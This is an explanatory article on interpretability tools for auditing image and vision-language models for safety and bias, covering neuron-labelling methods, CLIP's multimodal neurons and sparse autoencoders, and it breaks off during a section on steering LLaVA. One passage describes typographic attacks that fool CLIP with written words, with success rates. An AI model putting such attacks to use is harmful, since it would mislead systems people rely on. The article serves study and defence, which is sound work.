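# Multimodal interpretability tools and the auditing of AI systems for safety and bias

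## What is an AI audit, and what can looking inside the model add?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an artificial intelligence system against stated criteria, with findings that other people can check. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own promises. In many audits, the auditor tests the system from the outside by giving it a set of cases, recording the outputs and comparing the results across groups of people. Interpretability research looks inside the model, at the numbers it computes between input and output. Some newer interpretability tools work with images and text together, and their makers propose using them to audit AI systems for safety and bias.

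*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces AI auditing to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues and takes the basic idea from accounting, where an independent examiner checks a company's books and reports to those who rely on them. It separates compliance audits, which compare a system with fixed rules, from risk audits, in which the auditor asks more openly what could go wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system's properties. Looking inside the model could serve either purpose. An auditor might do so to verify a bank's claim that its model does not use applicants' age, or to evaluate the model by searching for the cues it does use.

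### The model, the system and the organisation

An auditor also has to decide what to examine. For example, an employer might screen job applicants with recorded video interviews. The model is the trained network that turns video frames into a score. The deployed system also includes the cut-off score for an invitation, the recording instructions for applicants and the recruiter who may overrule the score. Staff at the organisation behind both choose the training data, decide when to retrain the model and answer complaints.

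Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect assurance about a model to go out of date fastest, because models change and people find new ways around their safeguards. They expect assurance about logging and access controls to last longer, and assurance about governance to last longest. They also rate model-level audits as the most costly and the most likely to delay a release. These are their own judgements, based on auditing standards and earlier literature; they did not time any real audits.

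Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor examines part of a system soundly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. A common cause is configuration drift, in which the model stays the same but somebody changes a filter, connects a new tool or sends some users to a different model. The invented employer could lower its cut-off score and invite quite different people without changing the network. Since interpretability tools examine the network, an auditor who relied on them alone would miss the change.

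### What an outcome audit finds, and what it leaves open

An outcome audit compares inputs and outputs only. Suppose that 400 people from group A and 250 from group B apply to the invented employer, and that the software invites 200 and 90 of them. The selection rates are 50% and 36%. The disparate-impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher:

0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets a four-fifths rule of thumb for job selection. Enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's software, with a ratio of 0.72, falls below that threshold. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that computer scientists who try to make models fair often use this ratio as a measure of legal compliance. The rule's future is in doubt because the federal employment commission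 has moved to withdraw the guidance behind it, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

The auditor now knows there is a gap but cannot explain it. Suppose some applicants had good cameras and others did not, and the auditor sorts the results by camera quality.

| | Sharp recording | Blurred recording | All applicants |
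|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 of 300 invited (60%) | 20 of 100 invited (20%) | 200 of 400 invited (50%) |
| Group B | 60 of 100 invited (60%) | 30 of 150 invited (20%) | 90 of 250 invited (36%) |

Among people with similar recordings, the two groups do equally well. Group B does worse overall because more of its members sent blurred videos. If blur lowers the score, the model relies on a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicted the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to use. Giving everyone the same good camera should then bring both rates to 60% and the ratio to 1. But a different model that marked down group B's faces directly could produce the same overall rates of 50% and 36%, and new cameras would not change them. An auditor who checks only the ratio would get 0.72 for both models and could not tell them apart.

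A good ratio can also mislead. If blurred recordings had been equally common in both groups this year, the ratio would have been 1 and would not have revealed the shortcut until a year when the groups' cameras differed.

The outcome audit's table needed no access to the network, and the auditor could go further by deliberately blurring some sharp videos and scoring them again. But the auditor had to suspect that cameras might be involved and have a record of which videos were blurred. Recordings also differ in lighting, background, accent and eyeglasses, and nobody can list every cue in advance. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) raises the same difficulty about test sets, which seldom cover all the conditions a model will meet in use and can miss harmful biases that don't affect the test score. According to the paper, interpretability's distinctive advantage is that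 it lets people search a model for flaws in a more open-ended way, without listing the possible causes beforehand.

Such a search leaves some questions open. The employer could argue that its software treats people with the same recording alike. Members of group B could answer that an employer should not score people on their cameras. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness exclude one another and that the choice between them is normative. An auditor can settle what the model responds to, but whether that is acceptable depends on the criteria used.

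### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network is a long series of small calculations arranged in layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. A neuron is a single unit in the network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight that training has set, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

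Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant, also set in training. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input. The same neuron may have an activation of 0.1 for one photograph and 8.3 for another, though its weights stay fixed.

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing. Others are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, and Räuker and colleagues warn that explanations of such neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. Researchers therefore also look for features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for some property of the input. If h is the list of activations in a layer and d is a list of the same length that describes the direction, then

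strength of the feature = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

"Blurred recording" might correspond to high activation in one neuron, slightly raised activation in another and low activation in a third, although none of the three neurons tracks blur on its own. A single neuron is the special case in which the vector d has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose the auditor finds a feature that is strong in blurred videos. This is only a correlation, because the later layers may not use the feature. To test whether they do, the auditor needs a causal intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an internal activation to see whether the output changes. The auditor could change the input by blurring a sharp video. To change an internal activation, the auditor could set the blur feature to zero and run the same videos again. If the blurred videos now score about as well as the sharp ones,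 and the sharp ones keep their scores, the auditor has good evidence that the model was using blur.

Räuker and colleagues give a similar example. If one neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, switching it off should make an image classifier worse at recognising dogs. They add that the effect of changing a neuron can depend on the context and on which other neurons researchers change with it. Networks also contain redundant neurons, so an intervention that leaves the score unchanged is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a cue. Other neurons may carry the same information.

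Internal audit evidence consists of findings that come from a model's activations or weights, and not only from its outputs. Auditors need more access to obtain it than they need to test outputs alone. Mökander and colleagues describe a scale of access. At the lowest level, auditors see only public information about how the developer built the system. At the middle levels they can manipulate the model itself, and at the highest they have everything the developer has. Internal evidence becomes available at the middle levels, which many outside auditors never reach because some developers offer their models only through an interface that returns outputs.

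### Which inputs mattered, and what the model computed

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. A common technique calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and displays the results as a heat map over the image. For a rejected applicant, the map might be brightest over the face. The auditor would then know where to look, but not whether the model responded to skin tone, expression or blur, because all three occupy the same pixels. The technique also relies on a local approximation, so its explanations may fail for larger changes. Räuker and colleagues note that gradient-based attribution methods, such as this one, cannot directly show causes.

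Mechanistic methods are meant to establish which features those pixels activated and what the later layers did with them. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) contrast passive diagnosis, which involves no intervention, with causal tracing, in which researchers alter a model's internal state and watch the effect. Their main example of passive diagnosis is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether some property can be read from them. A successful probe for age in the hiring model would prove that the activations contain information about age, but not that age affects anyone's score, which is what a dispute about discrimination has to settle.

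### Two meanings of "multimodal"

A multimodal tool is an interpretability tool that itself works with more than one kind of data, usually images and text. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard example, MAIA, which is built around a vision-language model, a model that processes images and text together. MAIA runs experiments on other models, which may handle only images.

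"Multimodal" can also describe the model under study. Lin and colleagues survey models of this kind: CLIP, which matches images with captions, chatbots that answer questions about pictures, and programs that generate pictures from text. They report that researchers can adapt methods from language models with moderate adjustments, but need new methods to explain a model's internal representation of an image in terms people understand. The tool and the model can both be multimodal, as when MAIA's developers applied it to CLIP. The MIT group also applies the word to single units within a model. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, lists a paper on "multimodal neurons" in a model pretrained only on text. These neurons respond to particular image features once researchers connect image data to the model.

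An interpretability tool that is itself multimodal can report its findings in sentences and pictures that a non-specialist can follow, but if its vision-language model misdescribes an image, the mistake goes into the audit. When the model under study is multimodal, the auditor must also work out how much of an answer came from the picture and how much from the text.

### The argument in MIT's 2024 release

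*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* (MIT, 2024), MIT CSAIL's July 23 news release about MAIA, begins with the spread of AI into health care, finance, education, transportation and entertainment. It says that interpreting the mechanisms of these models "enables us to audit them for safety and biases" and may also deepen the understanding of intelligence itself. This argument contains three separate claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

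One claim is that internal study finds faults that outcome tests miss. A fair test would give two teams the same model with a known fault, let only one team examine its internals, and count the faults and false alarms each team reports. A discovery made with internal tools is weaker support, because a simpler test of the outputs might have found the same thing. The release's example of bias has this weakness. MAIA found that an image classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors, but it used the classifier's probability scores, which are outputs, and an outcome audit that sorted the dogs by colour could have found the same fault. Before MAIA, Räuker and colleagues had reviewed more than 300 works and judged the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive", with too little attention to diagnosing and repairing real faults.

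The claim that people can act on the findings in sectors such as health care and finance needs further evidence. The release names these sectors as places where AI is in use, but the experiments it describes are on general image models. Convincing evidence would show that someone located a fault inside a medical or credit model, used that finding to repair it, and got better results on new patients or borrowers with no serious loss of accuracy. Finance is the harder case for a tool built around images, since a lender's model may rely mainly on income and repayment records.

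The claim about science is the most cautious of the three, worded in the release only as a "potential". The knowledge gained could be about intelligence, and Rott Shaham says in the release that she would like to run similar experiments on human perception. It could also be about the task, as in what Räuker and colleagues call "microscope AI", where researchers study how a model solves a problem to learn about the problem itself. Either kind of knowledge has to be tested outside the model, by checking whether a prediction holds for human viewers or for the disease in question. Räuker and colleagues also warn that better basic understanding could do harm if it advanced risky capabilities faster than oversight. An audit finding can also be useful without being of scientific interest. For example, an employer would be glad to learn that its software marks people down for a cheap camera, though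 a vision scientist would probably learn nothing from it.

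## How can a tool describe in words what a neuron in an image model responds to?

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the dataset images that activate it most strongly, called its exemplars, and name what they have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen neurons, but one layer of an image model can contain thousands. Since 2017, researchers have built tools that automate the naming. The earliest could only choose labels from a fixed list and relied on a large collection of hand-labelled images. Later ones produce phrases, need no new annotation, and test a description on fresh images before accepting it.

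### Comparing a neuron with labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) started with pictures that people had already labelled. Their dataset, Broden, combines several older ones and covers more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a program can look up exactly which part of a photograph is a lamp.

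The method works on convolutional networks, in which the same neuron scans every part of an image and produces a grid of activations called an activation map. For each neuron, the program finds the activation that only 0.5% of positions in the dataset exceed. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image, keeps the region above that threshold, and compares this region with the labelled region for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

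IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the region where the neuron is strongly active, and L is the region people labelled with the concept. The bars count pixels, and the sums run over the images. For example, the concept could be "lamp", with three images. In the first, the neuron's region covers 30 pixels and the lamp covers 40, and they share 20, so together they cover 50. In the second, the neuron is active over 10 pixels but there is no lamp. In the third, the lamp covers 40 pixels but the neuron stays below its threshold.

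IoU = (20 + 0 + 0) / (50 + 10 + 40) = 0.20

Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector if its highest score for any concept is above 0.04, and they label it with that concept. The threshold is low partly because the neuron's region is so small. If sky filled a tenth of all pixels, a neuron that responded only to sky could score no more than about 0.05. But a concept about as large as the neuron's region passes with an overlap of roughly 8%, so a label that scores near the threshold may fit the neuron only loosely.

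To check the labels, the researchers asked people to rate them for AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. They included only neurons for which raters had accepted a human-written label. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the tool's labels, against 91% of human labels in a repeat test. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The tool did worse there because Broden had too few words for the simple patterns that early neurons detect.

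They also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons. They replaced the 256 neurons of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which preserved all the information the network needs for its task. The tool could then match 80% fewer distinct concepts. In this network, single neurons therefore matched human concepts far more often than random mixtures did.

The main restriction is the vocabulary. A neuron that responds to a concept not labelled in Broden gets a low score or a misleading label, however clear its behaviour. If nobody had labelled blurred regions, the auditor of the hiring software could not find a blur neuron this way and would again have to list the possible causes in advance.

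### Generating a description

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed list with a model that writes phrases. Their tool, MILAN, represents a neuron by 15 exemplars with the active regions marked. To train it, the researchers showed people the exemplars of 20,000 neurons from seven image models and asked what the marked regions had in common. Three people described each neuron.

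From these answers they trained a captioning model to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the exemplars E with the words d. A separate language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for a description with high pointwise mutual information:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Subtracting log p(d) penalises descriptions that would suit almost anything. In practice the full penalty produced clumsy English, because it also discouraged common words such as "the". The researchers therefore multiplied the penalty by a constant, λ, which they set to 0.2:

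score = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

One neuron in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to other grass. Two candidate descriptions of it might score as follows, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | Score without penalty | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.20 | −0.88 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.12 | 0.001 | −2.12 | −0.74 |

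An ordinary captioning model would pick "animals" because people say it more often. With the penalty, the longer phrase scores higher because, although it is less likely overall, it is 120 times as likely for these exemplars as for neurons in general.

Hernandez and colleagues measured how close the tools' descriptions came in meaning to those people had written, using four networks held out of training. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. The mistakes included "noodle dishes" for a neuron that responded to brass instruments, among other things, and "athletes" for one that responded to the crowd behind them. The researchers call this comparison a sanity check, not direct evidence that the tool is reliable. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, later found that labeling every neuron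 "depictions" agreed with the same human annotations better than any of the tools' descriptions did. They suspect that the annotators disagreed so much that vague answers scored higher.

Hernandez and colleagues also used MILAN for a small audit. Some researchers blur the faces in training photographs to protect privacy, and the team wanted to know whether models trained on such photographs still learn to detect faces. They ran MILAN on 12 image classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces and on their counterparts trained on ordinary photographs, then inspected every neuron whose description contained a word such as "face" or "nose". They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in the blurred-face models. Several of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female faces or Asian faces. An outcome audit could easily have missed this, since the models' task was to name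 objects. The counts are not proof, however, that any of these neurons changes a classification.

### Using CLIP to match images with words

MILAN depends on its 20,000 annotated neurons and may do badly on models that differ from them. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for annotated neurons by using CLIP, whose developers had already trained it on a very large number of captioned pictures. CLIP converts an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and the lists for a picture and a fitting caption are similar. The procedure has three steps:

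1. The user chooses a set of images, which need no labels, and a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP gives each image a similarity score with each word.
2. The user runs the same images through the model under study and records each neuron's average activation on each image.
3. For each neuron, the program picks the word whose similarity scores best follow the neuron's activations.

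Suppose a neuron is highly active for a dog on a lawn and a dog on a sofa, but hardly active for an empty lawn. CLIP's scores for "dog" follow the same pattern, but its scores for "grass" do not, so the tool labels the neuron "dog".

The accuracy of the descriptions depends heavily on how the program compares the two patterns. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, because each neuron there stands for a known class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, ordinary cosine similarity gave the right name for about 10% of the neurons, averaged over four sets of images. They also tested a rule similar to MILAN's, which focuses on the most activating images and penalises words that suit many neurons. It averaged 77% and reached 95% on the best sets.

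The tool is also fast. On the hardware used in the paper, it labelled all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds, while MILAN took 55 minutes and 30 seconds and Network Dissection took more than four hours. At that speed, an auditor could relabel a model every time the developer retrained it.

Neurons in hidden layers are harder to label, because nobody knows the right answer in advance and a neuron may not stand for anything with a name. Oikarinen and Weng evaluated the labels for 500 randomly chosen neurons and judged 65.5% of them a good match. They also note that the tool averages a neuron's activity over the whole image, which discards where the neuron was active and makes small or simple patterns harder to identify. The tool may fail on specialised pictures that CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical images, and a single word cannot describe every neuron.

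### Testing a description on new images

Bai and colleagues' tool, Describe-and-Dissect, addresses the single-word labels and the missing locations. It adds close-up crops of the most active regions to the image set, and a captioning model then describes each highly activating image. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, uses the captions to write five candidate descriptions of what they have in common. The tool needs no word list or new training.

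The program then tests the candidate descriptions by having an image generator draw ten pictures for each one and feeding them all to the model under study. The candidate whose pictures activate the neuron most strongly tends to score highest, although the score also depends on how closely the pictures resemble the original exemplars. This test can expose coincidences in the original images. If every shark in the dataset happened to be swimming near a boat, the exemplars alone would not show whether the neuron responded to sharks or boats, but new pictures of each might.

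Paid raters saw ten exemplars and four competing descriptions for each neuron, and for ResNet-50 they chose the description from Describe-and-Dissect as best 50.89% of the time. CLIP-Dissect came next with 23.11%. Most of the gain seems to come from the better captions, since adding the generated pictures raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5 in a separate test. The raters judged how well the words fitted the exemplars, which cover only the neuron's strongest responses.

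A description can fit a neuron's exemplars without showing how much the model depends on that neuron. Bai and colleagues applied their tool to a ResNet-50 that classifies satellite images by land cover. The tool labelled 41.65% of the neurons in one layer "fishing", and removing all of them did not change the model's accuracy of 95.26%. Removing the 29.74% with labels such as "pink" and "purple" cut accuracy to 24.33%. The researchers concluded that the model relied on irrelevant colours, but those labels may instead have been poor descriptions of neurons that tracked something useful.

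Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, question an assumption behind all these tools, that every neuron has a describable function. Their method, SIEVE, begins by dropping neurons whose strongest activations do not stand out clearly from their typical ones. For the rest, it takes the 20 most activating images, crops them to the active region and sorts the crops into groups, so that a neuron with several unrelated triggers can receive several descriptions. CLIP proposes two concepts for each group. An image generator then draws pictures of each concept, and the program calculates the activation rate:

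activation rate = generated pictures that activate the neuron above T / all generated pictures

T is the activation that only 1% of the ordinary images exceed. For one neuron, pictures of "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and pictures of "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26, so the method kept the first description and rejected the second.

On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect and 51.46% for Describe-and-Dissect. Only 1% of ordinary images pass the threshold, so even the lower figures are far above chance. Part of SIEVE's lead comes from a verification step that discards descriptions scoring below its own initial average and recalculates the average from the rest. Without this step SIEVE reached 72.87%, a figure that still excludes the neurons it set aside as unclear.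 On the final layer, where the right answers are known, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect did about equally well. An auditor may well prefer a tool that leaves doubtful neurons unlabeled, but its average is not directly comparable with that of a tool that labels them all.

SIEVE also goes back to choosing from a fixed list of concepts, and it depends on how well the generator can depict them. Its activation rate was 75.45% on a satellite-image model, compared with 84.40% on a model of everyday places, and Ji and colleagues show that the generated pictures look quite unlike real aerial views. A generator may also add things beyond the requested concept. For example, its pictures of sharks will usually include water, so a neuron that responds to water could still be mistaken for a shark detector.

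### Neurons in CLIP that respond to pictures and words

Several of these tools use CLIP as a measuring instrument, but it also has neurons of its own. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied, mostly by hand, the half of CLIP that processes images. They looked at exemplars, computed artificial images that strongly activate each neuron, and fed the model pictures of printed English words.

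One neuron in the image model CLIP responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, real spiders and an image of the word "spider". Researchers compared it with human brain neurons described in 2005, one of which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. A person detector in an older image classifier responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. CLIP learned from images with captions, and many different pictures can have captions on the same topic, which may explain why its neurons group things by meaning as well as appearance.

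Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from one layer and could interpret 76% of them. Another 18% were polysemantic, and the remaining 6% made no sense to them. Even a complete list of what each neuron responds to would miss some of what the model can recognise. OpenAI's companion post, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

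Several neurons linked social groups with harmful ideas. One responded to images of words such as "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". An immigration neuron responded to Latin America. OpenAI also reports a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. To check whether the link with terrorism extended beyond one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's overall activations for pictures of different words. Excluding words that contain "terror", the closest to "terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction.

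The images that activate a neuron most strongly may not show everything it responds to. For a neuron that responds to African countries, researchers collected more than 400 images at all levels of activation and labelled them without seeing the levels. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to relate mostly to ethnicity. A tool that captions only the top 15 or 20 images would probably have described this as a neuron for African countries and missed its response to ordinary photographs of people.

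Goh and colleagues call such neurons a warning sign, not proof of biased behaviour. They point out that a neuron for hateful content might help a model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. Proof would require a causal intervention. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later tested such an intervention on image captioning in a different kind of model, and found that altering such neurons could remove a concept from the caption.

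### Why written words could mislead CLIP

If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its written name, the model's later calculations may not distinguish between the two. CLIP has a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog activates that neuron, and CLIP may then classify the dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. It requires no programming or access to the model, and handwriting on a piece of paper can be enough.

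To measure how often the attack works, the researchers added text at eight fixed places on 1,000 photographs, altering about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if CLIP's top answer changed to the intended class.

| Text added | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
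| "$$$" | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The discovery is a partial test of whether looking inside a model finds faults that output tests miss. According to the contribution notes published with Goh and colleagues' article, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team found that it used text to classify images. The researchers then found the attack words "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons sensitive to text, and "shark", "pizza" and "iPod" by trying class names one after another, which requires only the model's outputs. Someone who already suspected that CLIP read text could therefore have found the weakness without looking inside the model. Examining the neurons also gave the researchers less obvious words, such as "meow", and an explanation of why they worked.

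The same weakness could affect tools that use CLIP to label neurons in other models. If the test images contain signs, captions or watermarks, CLIP may score the written words instead of the objects and give the neuron the wrong label. The associations CLIP makes with social groups could also enter the labels, so an auditor who finds an offensive label would have to check whether the bias comes from the audited model or from CLIP.

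## How do sparse autoencoders separate the concepts mixed inside a vision-language model?

The tools in the previous section describe one neuron at a time. They work poorly when a neuron responds to several unrelated things, and they miss concepts spread over many neurons, as San Francisco may be in CLIP. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of a larger model. It represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, so an auditor can examine features instead of neurons.

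### Three concepts in two neurons

A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours and two neurons whose activations can be negative.

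| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An image with several colours produces the sum of the rows for those colours. Both neurons are polysemantic because neuron 1 varies with all three colours and neuron 2 with green and blue. An activation of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean either green or blue.

The auditor can identify the colours by reading the two neurons together. The auditor calculates the strength of each colour's direction, as for any feature, and replaces negative results with zero. For pure red, the strengths are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only red remains. For red and green together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The auditor correctly finds red and green, though at half their true strength.

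The method fails when all three colours are present. Equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel out, so white produces the same activations as black. A dark red, with only one-third red, produces the same activations as a salmon pink with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue. The method therefore depends on sparsity, which means only a few of the possible concepts are present at once. Photographs plausibly meet this condition, since each shows only a few of the things a model can recognise.

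For larger networks, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a calculation of this kind can identify any set of active features up to the order of √d in size, where d is the number of neurons, if the features' directions are well spread. If features are active at random, it usually works for larger sets, up to the order of d / log n, where n is the total number of features.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. They trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warn that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

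### How an SAE learns the features

In the colour example, the researchers chose the directions. In a real model nobody knows them in advance, so the SAE must learn them from the activations. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, give the standard equations:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec h

Here x is the list of activations in one layer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder, W_enc, turns x into a longer list, h, with one entry for each feature, and b shifts the point at which each feature becomes active. The decoder, W_dec, turns h back into x′, an approximation of the original activations. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the loss as small as possible:

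L = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which grows as x′ departs from x. Without it, the features could be unrelated to the model. The second term contains ‖h‖₁, the L1 norm of h, which equals the sum of the feature activations because none of them is negative. This term penalises explanations that use many features, and α sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the two neurons have activations of 1/3 and 0. An SAE with the three colour directions could reconstruct them perfectly as either dark red or salmon. The L1 norm is 1/3 for dark red and 7/3 for salmon. If α is 0.1, the losses are 0.033 and 0.233, so training favours dark red, which is wrong if the picture was salmon. The penalty relies on the assumption that few concepts are present and provides no way to test it.

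Raising α leaves fewer active features, but it also makes the reconstruction worse. If each direction has a fixed length of 1, the red activation that minimises the loss in this example is 1/3 − α/2. When α is 0.1, this activation is 0.28, which is slightly too low. Once α reaches 2/3, the activation is zero and the SAE no longer represents the red.

Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. A strict limit, like a high α, loses more of the information in the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) measured this loss in CLIP. With an average of 50 active features per image, the SAE accounted for 74.9% of the variation in the activations, compared with 66.8% for 20 features and 31.3% for one. The paper uses 20, which leaves out a third of the variation, and that third could contain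 the cue an auditor is looking for.

### Naming the features

Training produces numbered features without names. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, describe a way to name them automatically in a model that answers questions about pictures. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, use the same procedure on more models:

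1. The program collects up to five examples, each an image with its text, that activate the feature most strongly.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, studies the examples and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...".
3. GPT-4o-mini then receives the description with new examples. Some activate the feature, and others are random questions about pictures. It marks each example as matching the description or not.
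4. The program compares these marks with the truth and calculates the F1 score.

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For instance, a description might be tested on ten new examples that activate the feature and ten random ones. If it matches eight of the first ten and two of the random ones, there are eight hits, two misses and two false alarms, so F1 is 16/20, or 0.8. One feature in the papers, described as "facing direction relations", has this score.

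In a second version of the procedure, GPT-4o-mini also receives heatmaps of the model's attention. An attention head is a part of the model that moves information from one position in the input to another. The researchers estimate which heads contribute most to the feature and mark where in the image those heads draw information from. Both papers report a typical gain of about 0.2 in F1, but they describe it as an early result and do not break it down further.

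The heatmaps are used in both naming and scoring, so the gain could come from better descriptions or from easier scoring. Random questions also make the test lenient. If most of them concern colours or numbers of objects, the vague description "spatial relations" would score about as well as "facing direction". Examples that involve other spatial relations would be a harder test. Batra and colleagues use the names only as a qualitative check and review them by hand.

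### Does each feature stand for one thing?

Pach and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no names. Their monosemanticity score asks whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. DINOv2, a separate image model, supplies a similarity, s, for every pair of images. The program rescales the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1 and weights each pair by the product of its two activations:

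score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different images. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but its text describes a weighted average, and only a weighted average could produce the high scores it reports. For example, a feature active only for two koala photographs with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9, while a feature active only for a photograph of a koala and one of a ruler, with a similarity of 0.1, scores 0.1.

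To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people the top 16 images for each of two neurons or features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. They collected answers for 1,000 pairs. People agreed with the score on about 56% of pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other, and on more than 90% of pairs whose scores were furthest apart.

Every original CLIP neuron in the tested layers scored below 0.02. The best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had only as many features as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The averages were much lower, ranging from 0.03 to 0.23. Stricter sparsity raised the average. In one comparison, it rose from 0.07 with 50 active features per image to 0.37 with one, but the one-feature setting lost most of the variation.

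The comparison probably overstates how much the original neurons mix concepts. Their average score was 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, so the measure hardly distinguishes between them. This is likely because they are at least slightly active for almost every image, which brings the weighted average close to the similarity of two random images. Goh and colleagues, who looked at exemplars instead, could interpret most of the neurons they sampled in a different version of CLIP. When Pach and colleagues compared the images using a CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the SAE features still scored higher, but by much less, averaging between 0.52 and 0.63 against 0.48 for the original neurons.

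### Steering LLaVA with one feature

A high score does not show that a model uses the feature. Pach and colleagues tested whether it does by steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding, amplifying or removing a feature while it runs. They used LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Lin and colleagues explain that models of this type connect a vision encoder, such as CLIP, to a language model through a small bridge network. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after the vision encoder, fixed one feature at a chosen value, and passed the reconstructed activations on, leaving the language model unchanged.

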